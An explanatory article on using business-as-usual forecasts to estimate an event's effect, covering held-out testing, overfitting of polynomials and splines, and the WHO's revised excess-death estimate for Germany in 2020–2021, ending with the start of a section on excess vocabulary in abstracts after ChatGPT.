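# Business-as-usual forecasts: measuring an event's effect and checking the forecast for overfitting

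## How a forecast stands in for what did not happen

A business-as-usual forecast, or baseline, is a prediction of what some quantity would have been if a particular event had not happened. Analysts use these forecasts to measure the effects of epidemics, lockdowns, new laws, price changes and advertising campaigns. They fit a statistical model to data from before the event, use it to forecast the event period, and subtract the forecast from what they observed to get the estimated effect. The method is most useful when an event affects everyone at once, because then there is no unaffected group for comparison.

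Suppose an ice-cream kiosk puts up a new sign on 1 June. It sold 100 cones a day in May and sells 150 a day in June. The sign may not have caused the whole increase, since June is warmer than May and people buy more ice cream in warm weather. The owner needs to know how many cones the kiosk would have sold this June, in the same weather, without the sign. Nobody can observe this number, called the counterfactual, because the sign was there. But the owner can use sales and temperatures from earlier summers to work out how many cones the kiosk usually sells at each temperature, then apply that relationship to this June. If the resulting forecast is 140 cones a day, the estimated effect of the sign is 150 − 140 = 10 cones a day.

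Write Y for the observed outcome, C for the counterfactual and F for the forecast. Then:

- true effect = Y − C
- estimated effect = Y − F = (Y − C) + (C − F) = true effect + forecast error

If the kiosk would have sold 145 cones without the sign, the forecast was 5 too low, and the owner credits the sign with 10 cones when it brought in 5. The estimated effect is off by exactly the forecast error. A forecast that is too low inflates the effect, and one that is too high shrinks it or turns it negative. Cho (2026), in *Let Time Tell*, derives the same identity and splits the error into four parts: the influence of things the analyst did not observe, the gap between the real relationship and the closest curve the model can draw, the gap between that curve and the one the analyst got from limited data, and noise. The event-period data contain only the sum of effect and error, so the analyst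 cannot use them to separate the two. How good a forecast has to be depends on the size of the effect. A baseline that runs 5 percent too low is tolerable if the event moved the outcome by 40 percent but useless if it moved it by 3 percent.

After the influenza pandemic of 1918, the US Census Bureau compared death rates in 31 large cities with the rates for the same months a year earlier and called the difference "excess mortality", according to a history by the CDC, the US public health agency. In 1963 Robert Serfling of the CDC replaced the previous year's rates with a fitted curve: a straight-line trend plus a sine and a cosine wave that repeat every year. The curve gives the deaths to expect when there is no epidemic. In the social sciences a similar design is called interrupted time series, which Cho traces to Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley in 1963 and to George Box and George Tiao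 in 1975. The economist Hal Varian's 2017 slides on his 2016 paper, both titled *Causal Inference in Economics and Marketing*, summarise the procedure as train, test, treat, compare.

### Building the forecast

The analyst first chooses data that represent ordinary times. For influenza, these come from the months when the virus hardly circulates, and researchers disagree about which months those are. *Determinants of Influenza Mortality Trends*, a study of the United States from 1959 to 2016, used June to September, while *Pandemic Paradox*, another study of influenza deaths, used May to October. The first study warns that the choice of months affects the height of the baseline, and so the number of deaths attributed to influenza. If the event has a date, the data should stop before people began to react to it. For example, if shoppers put off purchases because they know a tax cut is coming,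 a model fitted to the last weeks before the cut will underestimate what sales would have been without it.

The predictors must be things the event cannot affect. For the kiosk, the owner can use temperature but not the number of people walking past, because the sign may draw people into the street. If the forecast used that number, it would rise along with sales, and subtracting it from actual sales would remove part of the sign's effect. Recent values of the outcome are also unsuitable. Yesterday's sales predict today's very well, but during the event yesterday's sales already include the effect.

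When a model predicts each day from the day before, the usual way to keep the event's effect out of the baseline is to use the model's own forecasts in place of the outcomes observed during the event. *Time Series Treatment Effects Analysis with Always-Missing Controls* (2025) does this for holidays. It uses days outside the holiday to estimate one number, φ, that links each day's outcome to the previous day's. It multiplies the last value before the holiday by φ to forecast the first holiday day, then multiplies that forecast by φ to forecast the second, and so on. Each forecast inherits the errors of the ones before it, so Cho instead models the outcome as a function of time and the calendar.

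An analyst working after the fact can use measurements that an ordinary forecaster would not have yet. In July, the kiosk owner can use June's temperatures to forecast June's sales, because they are on record and the sign did not affect them.

The analyst then fits the model to part of the pre-event data and tests it on the rest. Cerqua, Letta and Menchetti (2022), in *Causal inference and policy evaluation without a control group*, run several machine-learning algorithms on the pre-event data and keep the one that forecasts most accurately. Once a model has passed the test, it makes sense to refit it on all the pre-event data, including the part held back for testing, since the most recent months are usually the most informative about what comes next. The analyst uses the refitted model to forecast the event period, subtracts the forecast from the observed values, and adds up the daily or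 weekly differences if the question is about a total.

The last step is to put an interval around the estimate. The simplest method subtracts the upper and lower limits of the baseline from the observed figure, as *Estimated mortality due to seasonal influenza in southeast of Iran* does. That study also replaced negative weekly differences with zero, on the grounds that influenza does not prevent deaths. But forecast errors fall on both sides of zero, so an analyst who removes only the negative ones will find excess deaths even in a season that had none. A more thorough method is the bootstrap, which draws many artificial samples from the data and repeats the calculation on each. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) repeats every step on each sample, from fitting the model to averaging the effects, so that the interval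 includes the uncertainty in the fit.

Most intervals still assume that the chosen type of curve is correct. *Reconstructing severe acute respiratory infection dynamics from ICD-10 hospital discharge data*, a study of Ecuador from 2014 to 2023, estimated 77,352 hospital discharges above a Serfling baseline, with a 95 percent interval from 70,030 to 85,982. This kind of interval covers the scatter around the Serfling curve but not the possibility that the curve is the wrong type. Cho objects to standard practice for this reason, because many curves can fit the pre-event record equally well but diverge after it, and they diverge further the longer the forecast runs. *Let Time Tell* addresses this with Gaussian process regression, which keeps the whole family of smooth curves compatible with the data, so the interval widens with distance from the last fitted point.

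### Measuring the error

In-sample error is how far a model misses the data it was fitted to. Held-out, or out-of-sample, error is how far it misses data from ordinary times that the analyst left out of the fitting. Only held-out error is a useful measure of how well the model forecasts, because a flexible enough model can match any past data. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns that the size of in-sample errors is not a reliable guide to the size of true forecast errors.

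Three summaries of these errors are common. Take each error as the observed value minus the forecast.

- Root-mean-square error (RMSE): square the errors, average them, and take the square root. Large misses count heavily.
- Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE): express each miss as a percentage of the observed value, ignore its sign, and average.
- Bias: average the errors with their signs on. A positive bias means the forecasts run too low.

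Bias deserves more attention than it usually gets when measuring an effect. Suppose the kiosk sells 200, 240, 160 and 200 cones on four held-out days, and the owner is choosing between two models.

| | Forecasts | Errors | RMSE | MAPE | Bias | False effect over the four days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 180, 250, 180, 190 | +20, −10, −20, +10 | 15.8 | 7.9% | 0 | 0 cones |
| Model B | 190, 230, 150, 190 | +10, +10, +10, +10 | 10 | 5.1% | +10 | 40 cones |

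Model B has a lower RMSE and MAPE than Model A, but it is the worse baseline for a total because its errors all have the same sign and add up, while Model A's cancel. The same thing can happen with real data. In a worked example by Hyndman in *Forecasting in R*, RMSE fell from 52.6 on the fitted data to 35.1 on the test data, and MAPE fell from 12.6 to 5.8 percent, but the mean error rose from 9.9 to 21.6. Used as a baseline, that model would have shown an effect of about 22 units per period where there was none.

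*Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting* (2025) tested machine-learning counterfactuals against six past experiments with known outcomes. The method got the existence and direction of the effects right, but the learning algorithms biased the estimates of their size, especially when old training data were used for a long evaluation. Explicitly accounting for bias when tuning the models improved the results.

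### Choosing what to hold out

The choice of held-out data matters as much as the choice of error measure. Much machine-learning software defaults to a random split, fitting the model on, say, four fifths of the observations and testing it on the rest. This is a poor test for data ordered in time, because if 15 July is in the test set, 14 and 16 July are probably in the fitted data, and the model only has to fill a one-day gap.

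Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, use the term leakage for fitting a model with information that would not be available at the time of a real forecast. In their example, a county's data are used for fitting in every year except the fifth, so the model has already used years six and seven when it is tested on year five. This makes the test error misleadingly small, which becomes apparent only when the model forecasts the actual future. For forecasting problems, they say the data must be split by time, with earlier periods used for fitting and later ones for testing.

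The owner can hold out the last block of data, fitting on data up to last August and forecasting September to May, or whatever stretch is about as long as the event period. This agrees with Armstrong's advice in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001) to test a method in the situations where people will use it. But this tests only one block, so if that autumn was unusually easy to predict, the error will look smaller than it should.

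A rolling-origin test reduces the role of luck. The analyst fits the model on data up to the end of 2015 and forecasts 2016, then fits it up to the end of 2016 and forecasts 2017, and so on until the pre-event data run out. Each forecast is one year ahead, and the spread of the errors shows how much the forecast's quality varies from year to year. An analyst who compares dozens of models this way and reports the smallest error should still expect somewhat larger errors afterwards, because the best model's lead will be partly luck. Cho sets the smoothness of the curve from the spacing of the inputs alone, because tuning it against outcomes can also cause overfitting when the model has to forecast beyond its data.

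A placebo test runs the entire method, including the subtraction, where there was no event. In the in-time version that Cerqua (2026) describes in *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons*, the analyst picks a fictitious date before the real one, uses only information available at that date, and estimates the "effect" over the following periods, which should be near zero. Repeating the test with several dates shows whether a good result was a fluke. In *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects*, the placebo effect for the last period before the treatment was 0.011 with a standard error of 0.010, which is close enough to zero to pass but covers only one period. Cho points out that one-step placebos test the shortest and easiest forecast the model will have to make, so passing one is weak evidence of accuracy at month twelve.

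### Why a closer fit can forecast worse

Imagine running the pre-event years over and over, with the same underlying pattern and fresh random noise each time, and fitting the same type of model to each run. The expected squared error of a forecast then splits exactly into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here is the distance between the average of all those forecasts and the value the true pattern would give. The average error on one held-out stretch is a rough estimate of it. Variance is how much the forecasts scatter from run to run. Noise is the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which no model removes. More flexible models tend to have lower bias but higher variance, because they also fit the noise in their training data. A model is overfitting when the added variance outweighs the reduction in bias.

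Polynomials in time show how quickly this happens. Suppose we fit polynomials of increasing degree (the highest power of time in the equation) to five yearly figures that scatter independently around a constant level. The table gives the theoretical average squared error, in multiples of the noise variance.

| Polynomial degree | On the five fitted years | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
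| 0 (the five-year average) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 (straight line) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 25.2 | 193 |
| 4 | 0 | 252 | 4,452 |

Each successive row of the table shows a curve that fits the past better but forecasts worse. The degree-4 curve passes through all five points exactly, but a year later its typical error is about 16 times the size of the noise. These forecast errors are all variance and no bias, because every curve in the table could have matched the flat line.

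If the true level is rising, the five-year average is biased, because it estimates the level in the middle year and not the next one. The straight line is unbiased, but estimating its slope adds variance. The line therefore forecasts better only if the yearly rise is more than about a third of the noise's standard deviation, and below that the average is more accurate despite its bias. The World Health Organization also used five years of data for its baseline of German deaths in 2020 and 2021.

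The extreme values in the table come from extrapolation, that is, forecasting beyond the range of the fitted data. *Pandemic Paradox* uses a fifth-degree polynomial for its long-run trend but runs less of this risk. It fits the polynomial to ten seasons of summer months, and the winters it has to fill mostly lie between those summers, with data on either side to constrain the curve. Regularisation also helps by penalising complexity, which pulls the model towards simpler shapes unless the data strongly favour a bend. It adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance, and the analyst can set its strength with a rolling-origin test.

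### What has to be true during the event

A forecast with small, unbiased errors on held-out data predicts ordinary times well. Treating the gap between the forecast and the observed outcome as an event's effect requires three further assumptions, all about the event period.

One condition is that the old relationships would have continued. If the kiosk had not put up a sign, it would have sold as many cones on a 25-degree day this June as on a 25-degree day in earlier summers. Cho's version of the condition is that, once the predictors are known, nothing unobserved shifts the expected outcome. Factors that stayed constant through the whole pre-event period can violate this condition. The fitted relationship absorbs their effects, so if one of them starts to change, the baseline will be wrong, and the earlier data could not have revealed the problem.

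The event must also not have affected the predictors. Cerqua, Letta and Menchetti suggest estimating the event's effect on each predictor and dropping those it affected. This is worth doing, although each estimate needs its own forecast and assumptions.

The remaining assumption is that no other shock happened at the same time. Cho's main application is handgun purchases in Washington, D.C., after the Supreme Court's *Heller* decision, which concerned the city's handgun ban. A presidential election followed within months, bringing nationwide anxiety about new gun restrictions. Any effect of that anxiety on purchases is part of the forecast error, so subtracting the forecast from actual purchases counts it as an effect of *Heller*. Cerqua, Letta and Menchetti concede that analysts cannot directly test whether other shocks were absent.

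Held-out error cannot show whether the event changed a predictor or whether another shock arrived at the same time, because all the held-out data come from before the event. Failing a placebo test is evidence against a model, but passing one does not show that the model is right, which is why Cho writes that the placebo "can only falsify". The tests can even miss a disturbance that began during the pre-event years, because the model fits it as part of the normal pattern.

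An analyst needs other data to tell whether something besides the event changed the outcome during the event period. If there are control units, meaning comparable people or places that the event did not affect, comparing against them cancels out any shock that hits everyone equally. Without control units, the analyst can check a second outcome. Varian gives the example of an advertising campaign, where the baseline is a forecast of visits without the ads. For this case, The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, proposed finding other series that the ads should not have affected but the same outside influences would have, and checking whether they also departed from their forecasts. If they did, the ads do not explain all of the change in visits. If they did not, the case that the ads caused the change is stronger, though it depends on how well the series were chosen. Cho notes that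 breaks in the old pattern become more likely the longer the event period runs, so an estimate for the first few weeks after an event is more trustworthy than one for its second year.

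## Excess deaths in Germany, 2020 and 2021

The covid-19 pandemic reached every part of Germany, so estimates of its death toll depend on a business-as-usual forecast of deaths from any cause. The estimated effect, which demographers call excess deaths, includes people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed, and it is lower if lockdowns prevented deaths from influenza or traffic accidents. It does not depend on how many people a country tested or how its doctors filled in death certificates, so it is useful for comparing countries.

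In May 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) published excess deaths for 194 countries over 2020 and 2021. Its figure for Germany was 195,000, while the figure from the World Mortality Dataset, a collection of national death counts that Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak compile, was about 85,000. The German authorities had attributed 115,537 deaths to covid-19, according to *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration*, a study of German mortality in those years.

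Germany registers its deaths reliably, so the gap between the two estimates had to come mainly from the baseline. In *Estimating excess mortality in high-income countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, De Nicola and Kauermann (2023) counted 2,009,259 deaths in Germany over the two years. Subtracting the estimated 195,000 excess deaths leaves a baseline of about 907,000 deaths a year. Germany had recorded more deaths than that in each of the five years before the pandemic, and the trend was upwards.

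### How the WHO baseline came to point downwards

Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describe the method. For each country with monthly death counts, WHO fitted a model to the pre-pandemic data, usually 2015 to 2019:

log(expected deaths in a month) = yearly curve + seasonal curve

Both curves are splines, smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces. The ends of the seasonal spline meet, so December runs smoothly into January. The software penalises bending and estimates the strength of the penalty from the same data. WHO used the default settings.

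A yearly spline of this kind continues as a straight line past the last year of data. The slope of that line depends heavily on the last part of the fitted curve, which can be a single year when there are only five years to fit.

WHO checks whether countries register all their deaths and scales up counts that look incomplete. It scaled up the German counts for 2016, 2017 and 2018, which needed no correction. Deaths did fall from 2018, when a strong influenza wave hit the country, to 2019, the final year before the forecast, but the scaling made the fall look much bigger. The spline followed this exaggerated fall, which made the baseline for 2020 and 2021 too low.

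*The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) corrected the estimate by using the unadjusted counts and replacing the yearly spline with a straight line. This gave 122,000 excess deaths, with a 95 percent interval from 101,000 to 143,000, which does not overlap the original interval of 161,000 to 229,000. Neither interval allows for errors in the counts or in the type of curve, and the original estimate had both.

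WHO also revised its estimate for Sweden, where it had needlessly adjusted the 2019 count, from 11,300 to 13,400 excess deaths. Germany's estimate changed again after the correction, to 101,505 in a later WHO dataset. *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration* could not find that figure in any of the WHO papers.

### Polynomials through five annual totals

Germany's Federal Statistical Office publishes the annual totals, so anyone can repeat the exercise on a small scale.

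| Year | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 893,825 |
| 2014 | 868,356 |
| 2015 | 925,200 |
| 2016 | 910,902 |
| 2017 | 932,272 |
| 2018 | 954,874 |
| 2019 | 939,520 |
| 2020 | 985,572 |
| 2021 | 1,023,687 |

Number the years so that 2015 is −2, 2017 is 0 and 2019 is 2, and call this number t. The least-squares line through 2015 to 2019 is

deaths = 932,554 + 7,261 × t

The forecast is 954,337 deaths for 2020 (t = 3) and 961,598 for 2021 (t = 4). The estimated excess is about 31,000 in 2020 and 62,000 in 2021, or 93,000 together. Adding a t² term turns the line into a parabola, and adding t³ and then t⁴ gives a cubic and then a quartic. The table below also includes degree 0, the plain five-year average.

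| Polynomial degree | In-sample error (RMSE) | Forecast for 2020 | Forecast for 2021 | Excess deaths, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,626 | 932,554 | 932,554 | 144,000 |
| 1 | 10,416 | 954,337 | 961,598 | 93,000 |
| 2 | 10,415 | 953,897 | 960,718 | 95,000 |
| 3 | 254 | 850,824 | 651,498 | 507,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 842,270 | 614,432 | 553,000 |

The cubic reduces the in-sample error by about 98 percent compared with the parabola, and the quartic has the lowest in-sample error in the table because it passes through all five points. But the quartic forecasts that without the pandemic, German deaths would have fallen by more than a third between 2019 and 2021. Using that forecast gives an estimate of 553,000 excess deaths, nearly five times the number of deaths the authorities attributed to covid-19.

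A held-out check reveals the problem without any knowledge of demography. It fits the same polynomials to deaths from 2013 to 2017 and forecasts 2018 and 2019, two ordinary years that together match the length of the event period. Errors are observed deaths minus forecast deaths.

| Polynomial degree | Error in 2018 | Error in 2019 | False effect over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12,931 | −14,367 | −1,436 |
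| 2 | +1,663 | −36,903 | −35,240 |
| 3 | +66,966 | +159,006 | +225,972 |
| 4 | −401,511 | −1,871,061 | −2,272,572 |

The quartic predicted 2.8 million deaths for 2019, three times the actual number. It fell steeply when fitted to 2015 to 2019 but rises steeply when fitted to 2013 to 2017, so it has no stable bias that an analyst could subtract. The parabola came within 1,700 deaths of the 2018 total and would have had the smallest error in a test that ended that year, but it was 37,000 too high in 2019. The line's total error over the two years is tiny only because two errors of around 13,000 or 14,000 happened to have opposite signs. Those single-year errors are a better guide to its accuracy, and they are nearly half of the 31,000 excess deaths it gives for 2020.

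### Why powers of time explode

In the fitted years t⁴ is at most 16, but it reaches 81 in 2020 and 256 in 2021. The terms of a high-degree polynomial largely offset one another within the fitted range, which keeps the curve close to the data. Outside that range the highest power grows fastest, so the terms no longer offset one another.

For Germany, adding a cubic term to the parabola changes the fit by at most 15,000 deaths in any fitted year, but it lowers the forecast by 103,000 deaths in 2020 and 309,000 in 2021. The fitted cubic equals the fitted parabola plus a multiple of (5t³ − 17t)/6, where t is the number of years since 2017. This expression takes the values −1, 2, 0, −2 and 1 in the five fitted years, then 14 in 2020 and 42 in 2021. Least squares sets the multiple at −7,362 because deaths were a little low in 2016 and a little high in 2018.

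A polynomial that passes exactly through its data also has a simple forecasting formula, which Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2024), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, give for any degree. For the quartic one year ahead it is

forecast for 2020 = 5 × (2019) − 10 × (2018) + 10 × (2017) − 5 × (2016) + 1 × (2015)

where each bracket stands for that year's deaths. The weight on 2018 is −10, so if influenza killed 10,000 more people than usual that year, the forecast for 2020 drops by 100,000. For 2021 the weight on 2018 is −40, and the same influenza wave lowers the forecast by 400,000.

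Splines with straight ends cannot curve away like this, although they can still slope the wrong way. Comparing the line and the parabola helps show how WHO's two mistakes combined. On the official counts they differ by only about 1,300 excess deaths, so a little extra flexibility did no harm. But if the counts for 2016 to 2018 are scaled up by 2 percent (an illustration, not WHO's actual factor), the line gives 70,000 excess deaths and the parabola 184,000, because the parabola can bend down to meet the artificial drop in 2019.

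This agrees with a remark by Msemburi and colleagues that on unadjusted data the spline and the line gave similar estimates for Germany. So in WHO's analysis, the error would not have occurred without the scaling, and the spline's flexibility made it large. WHO's corrected figure of 122,000 also comes from a line, but it is still well above the 93,000 from a line through the official totals. Fitting on a logarithmic scale, as WHO did, changes the result by only a few hundred deaths, so most of the difference probably comes from the monthly counts that WHO used.

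### The case for straight lines, and where to start them

Fitting a straight line requires estimating only two numbers, but the analyst must also choose the first year of data to include. With the official totals, that choice changes the estimate of Germany's excess deaths by up to 34,000.

| First year fitted (last is always 2019) | Rise per year | Excess deaths, 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 11,328 | 72,000 |
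| 2014 | 13,320 | 59,000 |
| 2015 | 7,261 | 93,000 |
| 2016 | 10,846 | 75,000 |

Deaths in Germany rose by 6.5 percent from 2014 to 2015, according to a Federal Statistical Office release reported by Heilpraxisnet, a German health site. A trend line that starts in 2014, a low year, is therefore much steeper than one that starts in 2015. Many pandemic studies used 2015 to 2019, when deaths were high in the first year and low in the last, which flattens the trend and raises the estimated excess.

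Gill, Kehler and Schneider (2024), in *Meaning and prediction of ‘excess mortality’*, tried to settle the question with data on annual deaths in 31 European countries. For every year from 1965 to 2019, they forecast each country's total by extending a line through the totals of the previous few years. This rolling-origin test gave 55 forecasts for each country. They then measured the average percentage error over the whole period and the bias over 2015 to 2019.

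| Method | Average error | Bias, 2015 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Line through 2 years | 4.54% | 0.23% |
| Line through 3 years | 3.33% | 0.20% |
| Line through 5 years | 2.77% | 0.32% |
| Line through 7 years | 2.69% | 0.78% |
| Line through 9 years | 2.72% | 1.24% |
| Average of 4 years | 3.07% | 2.43% |
| Average of 5 years | 3.38% | 2.86% |

Short windows give erratic forecasts and long ones react too slowly when a trend changes, which is the trade-off between variance and bias. Gill and colleagues chose five years as a compromise, but there is little evidence for exactly five, since the bias figures for the shorter lines are uncertain by about half a percentage point or more. There is much stronger evidence against plain averages. The OECD used a five-year average and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, a four-year one, and both forecast too few deaths when deaths are rising. In the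 German example, the average gives 51,000 more excess deaths than the line.

Their test scores forecasts only one year ahead, but they also used the 2015 to 2019 line to forecast 2021, two years ahead, where a line is less accurate. Lines also overshoot when a trend turns. German deaths rose until the mid-1970s, fell until the mid-2000s and then rose again, and the five-year line overshot badly around 1970. Even in quiet periods, the 95 percent prediction intervals were somewhat too narrow. They should have missed about 85 of the pre-pandemic country-years but missed 105. Two of the misses were Germany in 1975 and 2002, when deaths exceeded the upper limit although the historical record shows no epidemic.

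### Ferenci's simulation

Tamás Ferenci got round the missing counterfactual in 2023 by inventing death records in which the true pattern is known. His model of weekly deaths has three parts:

log(expected deaths) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t² + A cos(2πw + φ) + random peaks

Here t is time in days and w is the position of the week within the year, from 0 to 1. Ferenci estimated the constants from German deaths between 2000 and 2019. The long-run trend is a shallow parabola that falls until about 2003 and then rises. The cosine wave puts deaths about 7 percent above the trend in winter and 7 percent below it in summer. Each year has a 45 percent chance of a winter peak, to imitate influenza, and a 40 percent chance of a shorter summer peak, to imitate a heatwave. A winter peak raises deaths by between 12 and 39 percent at its height. The simulated weekly count varies randomly around the expected value.

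Ferenci generated 1,000 such records running from 2000 to 2023. In each one he fitted four methods to data up to 2019, forecast 2020 to 2023, and compared the forecasts with the simulated deaths:

- the average of past years, starting in 2000, 2005, 2010, 2015 or 2019
- a straight line, starting in 2000, 2005, 2010 or 2015
- the WHO spline, with the same four starting years and several levels of flexibility
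- a spline method that Rolando Acosta and Rafael Irizarry published in 2020, also with several levels of flexibility

Except for very badly tuned splines, the average almost always did worst. It did well only in a variant where the true death rate never changed. The line was competitive with the splines if it started in a year after which the true curve was roughly straight. Starting earlier gave stable but biased forecasts, while starting later removed the bias but made the forecasts vary more.

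For the splines, flexibility mattered most. In the WHO method, a setting called k limits how much the yearly curve can bend. The best value was 3, and values above 5 were unacceptable. The software's default is 10. The WHO papers do not state a value, but they report default settings, so Ferenci thinks WHO probably used 10. Even k = 5 needed data from further back than 2015, where WHO's record started. The Acosta–Irizarry method places one bending point every seven years by default, which worked well, but one every four years was too many. With fewer than seven years of data, the method fits a line instead of a spline, so it would have fitted a line to WHO's five years of data, as WHO later chose to do.

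Simple splines did best because national death totals change direction slowly. A curve with one gentle bend can follow twenty years of totals, and more flexibility only makes it fit influenza winters. The result is partly due to the design, because the simulated trend in the main scenario is a parabola, which suits a method with room for one bend. Ferenci also tried a straight trend, a flat trend and one that changes direction, and concluded that no method or setting was best for all of them.

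Ferenci also found that a spline fitted to the unadjusted German data turns downwards after 2019. This seems to conflict with WHO's finding that the spline and the line agreed once it had removed the scaling. The calendar may explain some of the difference. Ferenci's data use years made of whole weeks, and 2015 had 53 of them, which raises the first point and makes the series more uneven. WHO's monthly data avoid this. His version of the WHO method also differs slightly from the original, because it uses the exact date where WHO used the year.

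The simulation gives some support for using splines. They can use twenty years of data without the analyst having to guess when the latest trend began, and they can follow a change of direction that a line would miss. Jonas Schöley, a demographer at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, defended the WHO model in Science Media Center's *Global excess mortality due to COVID-19* (2022), a collection of expert comments for journalists. He called it state of the art and, after the corrections, reliable for countries with good death records. He argued that mistakes in large models are inevitable and that WHO had admitted and fixed this one promptly. He knew the model well but was not a complete outsider, since he had commented on part of the paper before publication and criticised the German figure afterwards.

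WHO also had a practical reason for using one flexible method. It had to produce baselines for 194 countries, some with rising deaths and some with falling ones, and could not easily choose a starting year for each. But plotting the fitted curve and its extension to 2021 would have revealed the German error without a simulation, because the plot would have shown expected deaths falling in a country where deaths had been rising for more than a decade.

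### Ageing

Lines and splines through total deaths have a weakness in common, which De Nicola and Kauermann raise against both: they ignore the age of the population. Total deaths are a sum over age groups,

deaths = Σ (people of each age × death rate at that age)

An aging population has more deaths because more people are in age groups with high death rates, while better medicine and living conditions reduce deaths by lowering the rate at each age. The trend in total deaths reflects both effects, so extending it works only if both continue at their recent pace. If an unusually large generation reaches its eighties in the year of the event, deaths will rise faster than the old trend, and the analyst will count some ordinary deaths of old age as excess.

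Ageing has a large enough effect on deaths in Germany to matter. *Todesursachen*, a page by the country's federal agency for civic education (bpb), uses Federal Statistical Office numbers to show that about 46,000 more people died in 2020 than in 2019, and that ageing alone would have added about 20,000 deaths. That leaves an excess of 26,000, not far from the line's 31,000. However, deaths in 2019 were low for reasons other than age, which makes the excess look bigger.

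Using several years avoids that problem but requires deciding whether death rates would have kept falling. Kowall, Standl, Oesterling and colleagues (2021), in *Excess mortality due to Covid-19*, calculated the 2020 baseline for Germany both ways. When they applied the average death rates of 2016 to 2019 to the 2020 population, deaths were 2.4 percent below the baseline. When they assumed that death rates would keep falling as they had since 2016, deaths were 0.9 percent above it. Based on the official total for 2020, that is roughly 24,000 fewer deaths than expected in the first case and 9,000 more in the second.

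So adjusting for age means forecasting the trend in death rates instead of the trend in deaths. Gill and colleagues object that age-adjusted baselines are too high when they leave out rising life expectancy, which hides some of the excess. For periods of several years, however, they accept that the best approach is to extrapolate the death rate for each age group and multiply it by the number of people in the group. Demographers can predict those numbers well, since nearly everyone who will be 80 next year is already 79 and on record.

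Estimates that account for age tend to be much lower than WHO's. Christoph Rothe, a statistician at the University of Mannheim, told the Science Media Center that work by De Nicola, Kauermann and Höhle put the two-year total at about 35,000, and the Federal Statistical Office's estimates put it at about 70,000. He considered both more reliable than WHO's 122,000. *On assessing excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* (De Nicola, Kauermann and Höhle, 2022), the first of the studies he cited, calculates expected deaths by age from data that begin in 2016. Whether 35,000 is too low depends on how much death rates would have fallen without the pandemic. The difference in 2020 between assuming falling rates and assuming constant rates, if repeated in 2021, would come to more than 60,000 deaths over the two years.

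### When noisy polynomials are good enough

Botosaru and colleagues show that flexible polynomials can still work as baselines, because their noise does not matter under certain conditions. They consider events that affect many units, such as people, firms or states, each with its own short record from before the event. The analyst uses a polynomial to estimate the effect on each unit separately, then averages the estimates. The average is right if the forecast errors average out to zero, even if the individual forecasts are poor.

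They prove that this holds for a wide range of processes. If each unit's outcome fluctuates around a constant level, or wanders in random steps that are as likely to go up as down, every past outcome has the same expected value as the future one. Any weighted sum of past outcomes whose weights add up to 1 therefore has the right expected value. Polynomial forecasts are weighted sums of this kind. The quartic's weights of 5, −10, 10, −5 and 1 add up to 1, even though they look absurd for German deaths. If the outcome also follows a steady trend, the polynomial's degree must be at least as high as the trend's, so a straight trend requires a line or a higher-degree polynomial.

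Their simulations show that too low a degree biases the estimate and too high a degree makes it noisy. With 1,000 units, five periods of past data and an outcome that rises by 1 each period, forecasting from the plain average gives an estimated effect of 3.0 when the true effect is zero. The line and the parabola both give an average effect of almost exactly zero, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.07. In another set of simulations, cubics had a standard error of 0.99 with 50 units and 0.24 with 1,000. Adding units reduces the noise but not the bias from using the plain average.

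They therefore warn against choosing the degree by held-out accuracy alone, which seems to contradict the lesson from Germany. Their reason is that the most accurate forecasts are often biased, and averaging cannot remove bias. They suggest reporting results for several degrees, such as 0 to 3.

The worked application covers 36 US states that introduced no-fault divorce, using five years of data before each law. Fitting lines and fitting parabolas both gave a small fall in female suicides that was not statistically significant, in agreement with earlier work that had a control group. This agreement is only mild support for the method, since a method with wide intervals would often find no significant effect.

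The result does not help with a single country, which has only one forecast error and nothing to average it with. In Germany, deaths from 2015 to 2019 scattered around the line with a standard deviation of about 13,400, a rough number because it comes from five points. If ordinary years keep scattering like that around a straight trend, the line and the quartic are both unbiased forecasts of the two-year total, but the line's typical error is about 37,000 deaths and the quartic's is about 1.1 million. The quartic's forecasts would have to be averaged over nearly 900 countries like Germany, with independent errors, to match the line's precision for one country, and WHO has only 194 member states.

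Dividing the country into parts does not help either. A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of past values, so fitting a quartic to each of Germany's 16 states and adding up the forecasts gives the same forecast as fitting one to the national total. The states' errors are not independent, because an influenza winter like that of 2018 raises deaths in many states at once. The theorem also requires that no unpredictable shock other than the event hits all the units together after the event begins.

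## Words in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates and revises text. Scientists soon began using LLMs on their papers, often without disclosing it, and nobody can reliably tell from a single abstract whether its authors used one. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common the practice was by adapting the idea of excess deaths, which Kobak had helped to count during the pandemic. Here the event is the release of ChatGPT, and the outcome is how often each word appears in abstracts on PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers.

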